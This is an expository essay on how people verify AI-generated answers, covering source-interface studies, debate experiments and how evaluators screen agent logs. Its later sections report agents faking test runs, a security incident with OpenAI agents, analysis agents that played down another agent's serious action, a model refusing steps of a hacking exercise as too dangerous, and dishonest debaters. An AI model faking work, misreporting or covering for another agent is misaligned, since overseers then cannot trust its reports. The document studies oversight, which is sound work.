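The rate of clicking on evidence in ScholarQA rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth query, while the rate of clicking through to papers in PaperFinder fell by 24%. Haddad and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' design, since ScholarQA hides most of its text until people click, while PaperFinder's list shows enough that experienced users can do without opening the papers.

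Both percentages are relative changes. A 27% rise would take a rate from 10% to 12.7%, so it doesn't mean that most users check the evidence. Users of both tools seldom clicked through to papers. They did so on at least 15% of PaperFinder's lists, but on only about 4% to 5.5% of ScholarQA's reports.

Haddad and colleagues interpret the rise in ScholarQA as learning. But people who click on links are also more likely to return to Asta. If the first-query figure includes people who never came back, the rate could have risen because users who click less had left. Those departures should have raised the rate in PaperFinder too, so the fall there is harder to dismiss.

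ScholarQA's users clicked through to papers more often from reports that a language model had rated high quality (5.5%) than from those it had rated low quality (3.8%). They seem to click mainly because a good report makes a paper look interesting. If they were mainly checking doubtful statements, we would expect more clicks from the low-quality reports. Opening papers out of interest is useful for research but won't catch many errors.

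In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison with 10 social scientists and 20 social science students. Each participant did two ten-minute searches for publications or datasets, one with an AI summary of the top five results and one without. They opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

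Thirty people are too few to settle the matter, because their click counts varied so widely that the data are compatible with both a small increase in clicks and a drop of about 40%, as large as the one on Google. Schott and colleagues say they chose the sample to look for patterns and collect comments, not to measure small effects. The direction of the difference also varied by topic, with fewer clicks on average on topics that people already knew (3.86 against 5.81) and slightly more on assigned topics (3.81 against 3.36).

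These participants often chose sources without opening them, even when they had no AI summary. Without one, they bookmarked an average of 5.87 results but opened only 4.67. The results page showed part of each abstract, which was apparently enough for them to decide that a paper was worth keeping.

### What the records leave out

A click doesn't show that anyone read the source. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page. Clicking on a paper in Asta opens its page on Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of scientific literature, where the user still has to find the full text and read it. The median ScholarQA session lasted 8 minutes, including about 2 minutes of waiting for the report, so few people could have read a whole paper during a session. They may have done so later, since half of ScholarQA's users went back to an earlier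 report.

Not clicking is just as ambiguous. Search engineers use the term "good abandonment" for when someone leaves without clicking because the results page answered their question. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) proposes to recognise such cases by training a model on complete search sessions that people have reviewed, because neither a click nor its absence reliably indicates success. If the migraine researcher looks up the usual dose of a drug and the summary gives it correctly, she loses nothing by stopping there, but the log would look the same if the dose were wrong.

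Researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and whether people opened more sources in those cases to tell justified from unjustified trust. Logs of everyday use don't include this information or what people concluded. Researchers can therefore use them to establish that summaries reduce visits to sources, but not how many mistakes follow.

Someone who wants a reading list will pick PaperFinder, and someone who wants an explanation will pick ScholarQA. This may account for much of the difference in how often users of the two tools open papers. Self-selection can affect even a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for all their queries. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites much less than the control group, but they may have been the people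 who cared least about visiting websites.

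## Interface designs that bring readers to the sources

Readers have little reason to click a numbered citation. They can't tell whether "[4]" leads to a decisive result or a passing remark without opening a long document and searching it. Designers have tried to shorten that search and keep sources in view. Some have also tried hiding the AI's verdict or changing the order of reading from case to case.

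### Shorter paths to the passage

A provenance link connects a statement in an AI text to the passage that supports it. The tool in *Traceable Text* (2024) links single phrases of a summary to the source. If a summary of a migraine trial said "attacks fell by a third over twelve weeks", a reader could click on "twelve weeks" to see the source sentence that gives the trial's length.

Software first has to match each statement to the relevant source passages. The system in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) splits the summary and its sources into sentences, breaks the summary into separate claims, retrieves source sentences with a similar meaning, and then assesses how they bear on each claim. The last step is needed because a sentence can resemble a claim without supporting it. "The drug reduced attacks" and "the drug did not reduce attacks" share nearly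 all their words, so a program that matched on similarity alone could offer the second as evidence for the first.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, go further and unfold a citation in small steps. Their prototype extends OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from open-access papers. One of its answers concerns whether ChatGPT makes people's ideas less diverse, and a reader can examine it like this:

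1. She clicks on a cited sentence, and the separate claims in it appear underneath.
2. She picks a claim and sees coloured bars that count the excerpts for and against it. The bars also separate papers that report their own evidence from papers that cite someone else's.
3. She opens a bar and reads the excerpts.
4. She clicks "show source", and the paper opens beside the answer at the highlighted passage, with an AI explanation of how it bears on the claim.
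5. If the passage cites an earlier study, she can expand it to see excerpts from that study too.

The researchers compared this with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about documents and links to passages in them. They loaded it with the same papers, including the earlier studies. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, spent ten minutes checking one claim with each tool. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence, and a doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims.

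| Average | Attribution gradients | Document chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of the rewritten claim | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Amount of evidence included | 3.33 | 2.60 |
| Evidence correctly recalled | 51.3% | 17.3% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the amount of evidence. The overall grades differed by more than a standard deviation, which is large for a change of interface.

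The recall scores are less impressive than they look, because Kambhamettu and colleagues chose the test items from the evidence list in their own interface, which they acknowledge favoured it. Chatbot users who answered "no" to a passage they had never seen were also marked wrong if it was in one of the papers, so the scores partly reflect what people had seen rather than what they remembered. Participants also answered a multiple-choice question on how well the evidence supported the claim. This came closest to testing whether they reached the right conclusion, but the researchers don't report the result in the paper's main text.

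With the new interface, participants opened a passage in its source a median of 20 times in ten minutes. That is far more than people do in everyday use, but checking evidence was their whole task and the researchers had just trained them to do it. They had about 30 seconds per passage, so they were reading excerpts in context and rarely whole papers. The researchers tested the five steps only together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

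The prototype is not ready for ordinary use. It runs too slowly, and the researchers had to prepare the papers in advance and find some of the earlier studies by hand. Even so, they could supply only 74.5% of the earlier studies. They describe the test as an estimate of the most the design could achieve.

### Where the sources sit

A chatbot can show the same sources in several places. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) compared four layouts with 372 people in the United States. Each participant used a chatbot to research a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay on it. Each source had a card with its title, website and a snippet of text.

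- Collapsible: the answer contains numbered badges, and the cards stay hidden until the reader clicks a button.
- Hover: a card pops up when the reader moves the pointer over a badge.
- Footer: all the cards stand at the end of each answer.
- Sidebar: the cards stand next to the answer, each level with the sentence that cites it, and move as the reader scrolls.

| Average per person | Collapsible | Hover | Footer | Sidebar |
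|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the pointer over a card | 5.5 times | 6.2 times | 26.0 times | 33.1 times |
| Opened a source to read it | 4.5 times | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Total time reading sources | 69 seconds | 23 seconds | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People opened the most sources in the layout that initially showed the least information about them. He and Liu suggest that having to expand something commits people to reading it. A simpler explanation is that people with the other layouts could read the title and snippet without opening anything. The many pointer movements in the footer and sidebar layouts are also weak evidence that people checked the sources, since a pointer can cross a permanently visible card on its way elsewhere.

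In every layout, people spent little time reading the sources. Even the collapsible group spent just over a minute on them on average, while the median participant took almost 23 minutes to finish the study. The number of citations hardly differed between layouts, perhaps because the instructions required at least four.

The researchers had a language model grade the essays for critical thinking. They report that the sidebar raised scores when the chatbot cited many sources and lowered them when it cited few. Their coefficients imply that the sidebar improved scores for combining several sources only above about 22 citations over the whole conversation. The average participant saw 26, so the typical benefit was small.

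People rated the sidebar less useful than the collapsible layout when there were few citations. Based on the published coefficients, it would have needed about 35 citations to be rated equally useful. Workload rose with the number of citations in the hover layout, where readers have to open each card separately. The sidebar had no clear effect on workload.

These crossovers are fragile because the researchers didn't control how many citations people saw. People who asked a fifth or sixth question saw more citations, but they may also have been more interested in the topic or better at writing essays. The abstract describes the sidebar's protection against information overload as unique, but hover cards showed nearly the same trend on the combined score for handling sources.

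He and Liu also found no significant effect of layout on trust or satisfaction, and concluded that designers can safely add some friction. However, the sidebar was rated less useful, which counts against that conclusion. The experiment does not show whether any layout would help people notice a wrong answer, because policy essays have no right answer.

### Signs that an answer is reliable

A chatbot can also display a factuality indicator, which shows how much to trust its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several kinds on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer. In one example, a user asks for the usual dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gives a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily, and the wrong one gives 500 mg. Below the answer, the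 screenshot might show "high confidence" or "low confidence", a percentage (85% or 30%), a row of source icons, icons with a sentence about how far the sources agree, or nothing.

People rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Correct answers scored 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to correctness, but the levels affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

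Source icons alone produced an average of 3.79, slightly more than confidence percentages (3.66), but no two indicators differed significantly on this measure after correction for multiple comparisons. The indicators' effects on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The indicators could still do harm outside an experiment, where people usually have to decide what to do before anyone tells them whether the answer is right.

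Participants were looking at a picture, so they could not open the sources. The experiment therefore tests how the appearance of sources affects an answer's credibility, not how consulting them affects a reader. In an earlier round of eight interviews, one person said that a link made it seem as if the AI had really done research. Someone who takes an icon as proof that the answer was checked has less reason to click on it.

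Confidence labels can have the same effect. Some interviewees took an 85% confidence label to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts showed exactly which part of the source the AI had used.

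Warren, Eser and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. Usage records suggest that people open sources much less often than this might imply. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in fifty still verifies answers some of the time.

### Evidence without a verdict

Labels and links leave the AI's conclusion in place, so they can't stop a reader from anchoring on it. Evaluative AI, an approach proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller, removes the conclusion. The system presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which a system gives an answer and then justifies it. Evaluative tools are also called hypothesis-driven, because the person picks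 a hypothesis and asks what evidence supports or contradicts it.

In the house-price experiment, Le and colleagues calculated that evidence with this formula:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

If excellent construction is four times as common among expensive houses as among others, it has a positive weight for "high price", while a fact that is rarer among them has a negative weight. The screen showed each fact's weight, and participants could switch between low, medium and high price to see how the weights changed.

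The three versions of the screen show which part of the design did the work.

| Share of questions on which people agreed with the model | Model right | Model wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence for it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.6 points |
| Evidence on all three prices, prediction hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

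Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the model whether it was right or wrong. People became much better at telling its good answers from its bad ones only when they had evidence on all three prices. This group also made slightly better probability estimates than the others. The task took about 18 minutes in every version.

The model was wrong on half of the questions, which favours any design that reduces agreement with it. Compared with the first version, the third lowered agreement by 6.6 points when the model was right and by 20.6 points when it was wrong. If the model were right more than about 76% of the time, showing its prediction would lead to more correct answers, even if everyone who stopped following a wrong prediction found the correct price.

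Hiding the verdict did not necessarily bring people closer to the source either. In a smaller follow-up, 95 participants explained their choices in writing. Those who had the evidence without a prediction or a choice of hypotheses often ignored it and went back to the plain facts about the house. Those with evidence on all three prices relied more on the model's weights. They may have decided better because they used the AI's analysis more fully.

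### The same accuracy with a different threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy from this approach. They gave 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether some of the words shared a given theme. The puzzles contained misleading words, and the AI help was GPT-4 output that the researchers had selected to be right 70% of the time. Some participants got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. Others got only the exploration tool, and a control group had no AI.

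Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

The researchers then looked at the kinds of mistakes people made, using two measures from signal detection theory:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

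The hit rate is the share of real themes that someone accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent themes that she accepts. Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1, and 2% about −2. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 2% of absent ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of absent ones has the same sensitivity but a threshold of 0, because she accepts themes on weaker evidence.

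People without AI had an evidence threshold of about 1.16. The threshold was 0.19 lower with a recommendation, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the exploration tool. It was 0.09 lower with the tool alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias", while hypothesis-driven tools leave people's standards of evidence unchanged.

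The data support a milder version of this. The gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is small enough to be due to chance, so the contrast is clear only for recommendations that came with explanations. Calling the shift a bias also assumes that the original threshold was right. A threshold of 1.16 is very cautious, and moving it towards 0 is an improvement if real and false themes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

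Whether a lower threshold matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and here the paper relies on an imagined case. In its opening, two forensic analysts identify the same suspect, Laura by accepting a system's recommendation and Sergio by exploring the evidence without one. The paper uses the story to explain why a lower threshold could lead to false accusations, but no forensic examiner took part in the experiment. The claim that experts are as susceptible as novices is also based on lay participants, some of whom knew more than others about topics relevant to the puzzles. The researchers list a study of real experts as future work.

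### Changing the order from case to case

If showing the AI's analysis first helps when the AI is right and harms when it is wrong, the best order varies from case to case. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a system that chooses the order. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. If the system estimated that the participant was more likely to be right than the AI, it asked for the participant's answer before showing the AI's recommendation. Otherwise, it showed the recommendation immediately.

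This requires one estimate of the AI's accuracy and another of the person's. The AI's confidence can serve as the first if it is well calibrated, meaning that the AI is right on about 60% of the cases in which it is 60% confident. People's confidence could not serve as the second, because in a small preliminary study it was unrelated to their accuracy. The researchers therefore modelled each participant. The participant first judged 20 cases alone, then a program inferred the rules they seemed to follow, which they could correct. For each new case, the system found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked how often the participant's rules would have got them right.

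It also discounted cases that were not very similar:

estimate = average over the ten cases of [w × result + (1 − w) × 0.5], with w = 2 / (2 + distance)

The result is 1 if her rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't. An identical case has a distance of 0 and counts fully, while a very distant one counts as a coin toss. If her rules got eight of the ten right and every case was at a distance of 2, the estimate would be 65% instead of 80%.

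In a test with 30 people, when either the person or the AI was right but not both, the system picked the right one in 76.4% of cases. A simpler rule that used only the AI's confidence did so in 66.7%.

The main experiment compared five arrangements, with an AI that was right 70% of the time and 289 participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation with its confidence | 72.0% |
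| Recommendation with both estimates shown | 75.8% |
| Order adapted to the estimates | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden when the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Adapting the order raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points compared with showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027), or about one extra correct answer in 20. Accuracy improved in cases where the AI was wrong and did not detectably fall where it was right. People found the adaptive version more complex.

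The experiment had no group that always answered first, so the gain may come entirely from committing to an answer first rather than from choosing the right moments to do so. A group that answered first in randomly selected cases would separate the two effects.

The design also does the most harm when its estimate is wrong. When the estimate favours the AI, the design deliberately uses anchoring to pull people towards the AI's recommendation. If the AI is wrong, the person sees the mistake before thinking about the case. Participants did much worse on these cases than on AI errors where the system had asked for their own answer first. Once people work out what the order means, a recommendation that appears at once becomes a hint to accept it, even if the screen shows no estimates.

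The migraine researcher could hardly use such a system, because it needs similar questions with known answers and a record of how she judged them. Few people have either for the questions they research. Simple rules can also capture five facts about a person's job far more easily than they can capture twenty papers. The researchers caution that their rule-based method may not suit tasks with text or images, and that they don't know whether it can model experts.

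### What the selection leaves out

An excerpt shown beside a claim comes from the source, but an AI system chose it. In the attribution gradients prototype, GPT-5.1 was instructed to extract results and to exclude weak or ambiguous evidence and most descriptions of methods. A reader checking whether the drug prevents migraines would see that attacks fell, but probably not the paragraph explaining that patients knew which treatment they were getting. The model also processed each paper in pieces of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so it could not compare a result on page 3 with a caveat on page 12.

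The choice of papers is a second filter on what readers see. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that their excerpts come only from sources connected to the original answer. If the answer engine missed the three largest negative trials, its evidence bars will show strong support, and readers who open every excerpt will still be misled. They suggest searching again for evidence on all sides before building the display.

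Evaluative tools have a related weakness, even when they show every fact. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence on a "medium" price was positive, and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone chose medium, but the price was high. The screen showed the facts about the house, but the plus and minus signs were the model's interpretation of them. The model also treated the facts as independent. If newer houses tend to be better built, adding separate weights for age and construction partly counts the same evidence twice.

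An extractive answer consists of passages copied from the sources, while an abstractive one puts their content into new words. Copying seems safer because it prevents the AI from turning "reduced attacks in adults over twelve weeks" into "prevents migraines". But it can't produce a statement that no single source contains, such as "Fourteen of the twenty trials found fewer attacks". Writing that statement requires counting the trials, and a reader can check it only by going through all twenty.

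Many systems compromise by joining short quotations with new text. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) objects that these quotations are often too short to contain a full claim. Some earlier work measured quotation by matching runs of 25 characters. The phrase "attacks fell significantly" is long enough to match, at 26 characters, but it omits whose attacks fell and compared with what. For quoted answers, the paper requires that the claims in the quotation entail the sentence they support, meaning that if the claims are true, the sentence must be true as well.

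A quotation can meet that standard and still mislead. Suppose the AI quotes a paper accurately as saying "Attacks fell by 40% in the treated group", but the next sentence reports a fall of 38% with a placebo. A reader who checks only the highlighted words will overestimate the drug's effect. Opening the paper at the quoted passage helps because the next sentence is then in view, but not if the caveat is ten pages away or in a paper that the system never retrieved. To find those omissions, the reader has to read something the AI did not choose, such as a random sample of the material.

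## Material too long to read in full

The migraine researcher could read her twenty papers in a week or two. Other sources, such as the records of thousands of AI agents at work, are so long that the people who have to judge them will see only a small part, which someone or something has to choose.

Experimenters have tested an extreme version of this problem, in which judges see only the passages that an advocate quotes to them.

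### One advocate or two

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. The stories were about 5,000 words long, and each question had two possible answers. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for different answers. In a consultancy, a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Advocates could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew the words were in the story. After each round, judges gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

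Most of the advocates were on New York University's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 in both roles. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument so that a program could pick the most persuasive.

| Advocates | Judges' accuracy after a debate | Judges' accuracy after a consultancy |
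|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% |

In the 2024 experiment, judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. They could leave out the passage that would have exposed them. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a reason to quote the passage a dishonest consultant would leave out.

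Judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though debates between people revealed less of the story, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8%. They seem to have done better because someone with the opposite aim chose some of the passages.

Judges also reached some wrong verdicts after debates. In 46% of these cases the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument, with some overlap between the two. In a quarter of the cases, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

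Michael and colleagues also scored judges on their confidence:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people, −1.24 after human consultancies, and about −1.2 with GPT-4 in either role. In the conditions that averaged below −1, judges were still right at least 74% of the time, but the formula deducts heavily for confident mistakes. For example, someone who is always 95% sure and is right three times out of four averages −1.14, even without extra rounds.

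The two experiments got different results with AI debaters. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at arguing for wrong answers, since judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued alone for the right one. It also quoted much less of the story than people did. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which may have argued better, and 21 judges who had passed a screening and practised for weeks. In their tests with AI judges, more persuasive advocates led to better verdicts in debates and worse ones in consultancies. If human judges respond in the same way, a single AI explanation will become riskier as models become more persuasive, unless the reader has another way to see the evidence.

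The judges were as accurate when they read a finished transcript as when they could ask the debaters questions. They also had a fair idea of when they were right. With finished transcripts, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly.

The results depend on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it, and the judge would have no way to find out. The two-sided explanations used in fact-checking had this weakness.

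The 2023 comparison between people was also not fully randomised, because the researchers added consultancies partway through and the participants changed over time. No judge in either experiment read the story before or after hearing the arguments, so neither experiment provides evidence about the effect of reading order.

### Later results with human judges

Researchers have since tried debate on real-world questions on which judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes 448 debates and 448 consultancies about COVID-19 claims. Some judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Both groups were more accurate after debates, but the mainstream judges benefited more. When mainstream judges were wrong both before and after the session, their confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and by 9.9% after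 a debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical topics that few people know about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides and had no private source to quote. Each human judge picked one of two statements, read a single debate or consultancy, and then picked again.

| Share of judges who were correct | Before | After |
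|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Of the three changes, only the gain after debates was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The paper's introduction says that the benefit carries over to related subjects, but the third row does not establish this.

Even the significant gain is modest. Judges in the debate group went from somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing to somewhat above it. The published percentages match 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debates and 39 out of 80 after the consultancies. With groups of that size, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' verdicts by weighted voting gave a higher final accuracy of 65.3%, up from 45.8% before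 the debate.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites two other experiments, from 2022, in which debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. It also cites work by Rein (2024) in which AI models debated about code in front of people who had never programmed, with mostly negative results.

None of the later experiments closely repeats the hidden-story design, so their weaker results don't refute the earlier ones. But the strongest gains come from experiments in which one text contained the answer, both sides had read it, and the software could confirm every quotation. A debate about whether a drug prevents migraines would be harder to settle, because the evidence is spread over many papers and an accurate quotation can come from a badly run trial.

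### How evaluators screen agent logs

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its log, also called a transcript, records the instructions it received, its messages, the commands it ran and the results. Evaluators read logs to find out why an agent failed or whether it succeeded by cheating, which they can't learn from a pass rate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produces thousands of logs in its tests, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, many with logs of more than 10,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes for one 10,000-word log and more than two years of full-time work for 6,390 of them.

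Evaluators therefore have AI models read the logs first. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives several models the formatted log and information about the intended solution. CAISI says each model returns a score, its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. It then averages across the models. In its published results, it counted a detection only if the average confidence was at least 5.

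Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, works in a similar way. The user writes a rubric describing the behaviour to look for, such as trying to open files that don't exist. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a model applies the rubric to each log separately, and a second step groups the results, for example by cause. The user can see the inputs, prompts and outputs of every step. Transluce's *Search and clustering* adds that the results can include citations to the log, and advises users to refine the rubric after seeing the first results.

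These citations link the AI's findings to their sources, so a reader can quickly spot a false alarm. They don't help the reader find missed events, because a model that overlooks an event produces no link to it. A person who reads only the flagged logs will learn how often the AI raises false alarms but not how much it misses.

The automated searches in AISI's tool Inspect Scout are called scanners. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven stages: define the purpose, organise the logs, inspect some of them, refine the question, design a scanner, validate it and use the results. People read logs at the third stage, before they design the scanner, and again at the sixth, when they compare its results with human labels.

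In an example from *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, so the researchers read some of its low-scoring logs. They found that it had sometimes declined to take important steps, calling them too dangerous. They then searched all the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found only a few refusals, because models refuse in many different words. So they defined four degrees of refusal and had a language model apply the definitions.

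Without the early reading, the researchers might have blamed the low scores on a lack of skill and never searched for refusals. But they chose logs by score and keyword rather than at random, a method that finds suspected problems quickly but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

Dubois and colleagues say that evaluators are often tempted to rush or skip the manual reading. They recommend that the people who label logs for validation should not know the scanner's answers or what the researcher hopes to find. They also recommend reading some logs the scanner didn't flag. In their own example, the researcher labelled the logs personally, on the grounds that refusals are fairly easy to recognise.

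Neither tool requires people to read the material before they see AI analysis. AISI's third stage also allows evaluators to question a language model about the logs. A Docent user can begin by asking for the main reasons an agent fails, and Transluce says she will receive a report. Docent also lets people record their own judgements of individual runs, so a careful team could do that before seeing any AI analysis. According to AISI, a newer tool called Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the log.

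### What METR's investigators could read

In the summer of 2026, two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident involving the company's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually explicit about how little of the material they could read themselves.

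They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 logs, many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. A million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read, so three people could not have finished even a handful of these logs in six days.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents looked for patterns, wrote summaries and picked out a few passages for people to inspect. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

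How thoroughly they could check a claim depended on the kind of claim:

- To find out how much of the activity their logs covered, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the log of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.
- To test their method for reconstructing when events happened, they compared its results with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
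- To check what the analysis agents said about individual episodes, they read selected passages. Those were difficult to interpret without the surrounding context, and in some cases they could not read enough of the log to confirm the account.

The first two checks compare a result with evidence that the analysis agents didn't select. The third is weaker, because the same agents chose the passages and wrote the account of them.

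Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expects that other errors remain. It also found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading. One wrote an account that METR considered substantially misleading because it played down how serious an action was. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the action sound worse than it was.

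That review shows why a second AI reading is a poor substitute for going back to the source. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could easily share a bias. The model was also one of those under investigation. METR found no specific case of deliberately misleading analysis, but could not rule it out.

METR admits that the investigators had to defer substantially to the AI and that the AI's biases probably affected their impressions. It also says that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both statements are plausible, and together they mean that an evaluator with only a few hours to read has to decide which material is most likely to expose errors.

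### A procedure for 2,000 logs

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 agent logs of about 10,000 words each. Reading them all would take her 1,333 hours. She could combine her own reading with AI screening like this:

1. She draws 59 logs at random and reads them in full, without any AI analysis.
2. She records codes for each log, which are short labels for what happened, such as "claims to have run a test that it never ran".
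3. She has an AI system code the same logs, and only then looks at its answers. Where they disagree, she returns to the log. She keeps her original codes and records any changes separately.
4. She writes a definition of each code that matters, and the AI applies it to all 2,000 logs. Suppose it flags 100 for the invented tests.
5. She takes those 100 and a random 299 of the 1,900 unflagged logs, shuffles them together, and codes them without seeing the flags.
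6. She reveals the flags and compares.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble sequential unmasking in forensic science, where examiners describe the evidence before seeing information that might bias them. Shuffling the logs in step 5 keeps the person reading them from knowing which ones the AI flagged. At 40 minutes a log, she reads for about 39 hours in step 1 and 266 in step 5, which together is less than a quarter of the time she would need to read every log.

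The number 59 comes from this formula:

chance of missing a feature = (1 − share of logs that have it)^(number of logs read)

If 5% of the logs show the feature, each random log has a 95% chance of not showing it. The chance that all 59 lack it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so she has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She would probably learn about any behaviour this common, even if she never thought to ask the AI about it.

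The 299 comes from the same formula with a share of 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%. If she reads 299 unflagged logs and finds no invented tests, she can be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than about 1% of the 1,900 logs, or 19. If she finds one, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 30 logs. She shouldn't count the first 59 logs towards the 299 if she used them to write the AI's instructions, because the AI is likely to do better on logs that shaped its definitions.

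Even if at most 1% of the unflagged logs contain an invented test, the AI may have missed a substantial share of all cases. Suppose 60 of the 100 flagged logs really contain one. Up to 19 more could be among the unflagged logs, for a total of 79, of which the AI would have found only 76%. The evaluator could still usefully report that agents invented tests in 3% to 4% of the logs, but not that the AI catches nearly every case.

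No experiment appears to have tested source-first reading of agent logs. The sampling arithmetic is sound in either order, but it doesn't establish that people notice more when they read the 59 logs before the AI's analysis than when they read them after it. That expectation is based on experiments with other material, such as X-rays and fingerprints, and on reports like METR's. An experimenter could test it by planting known problems in a set of logs, giving everyone an AI analysis that misses some of them, and randomly assigning evaluators to read the same logs before or after that analysis.

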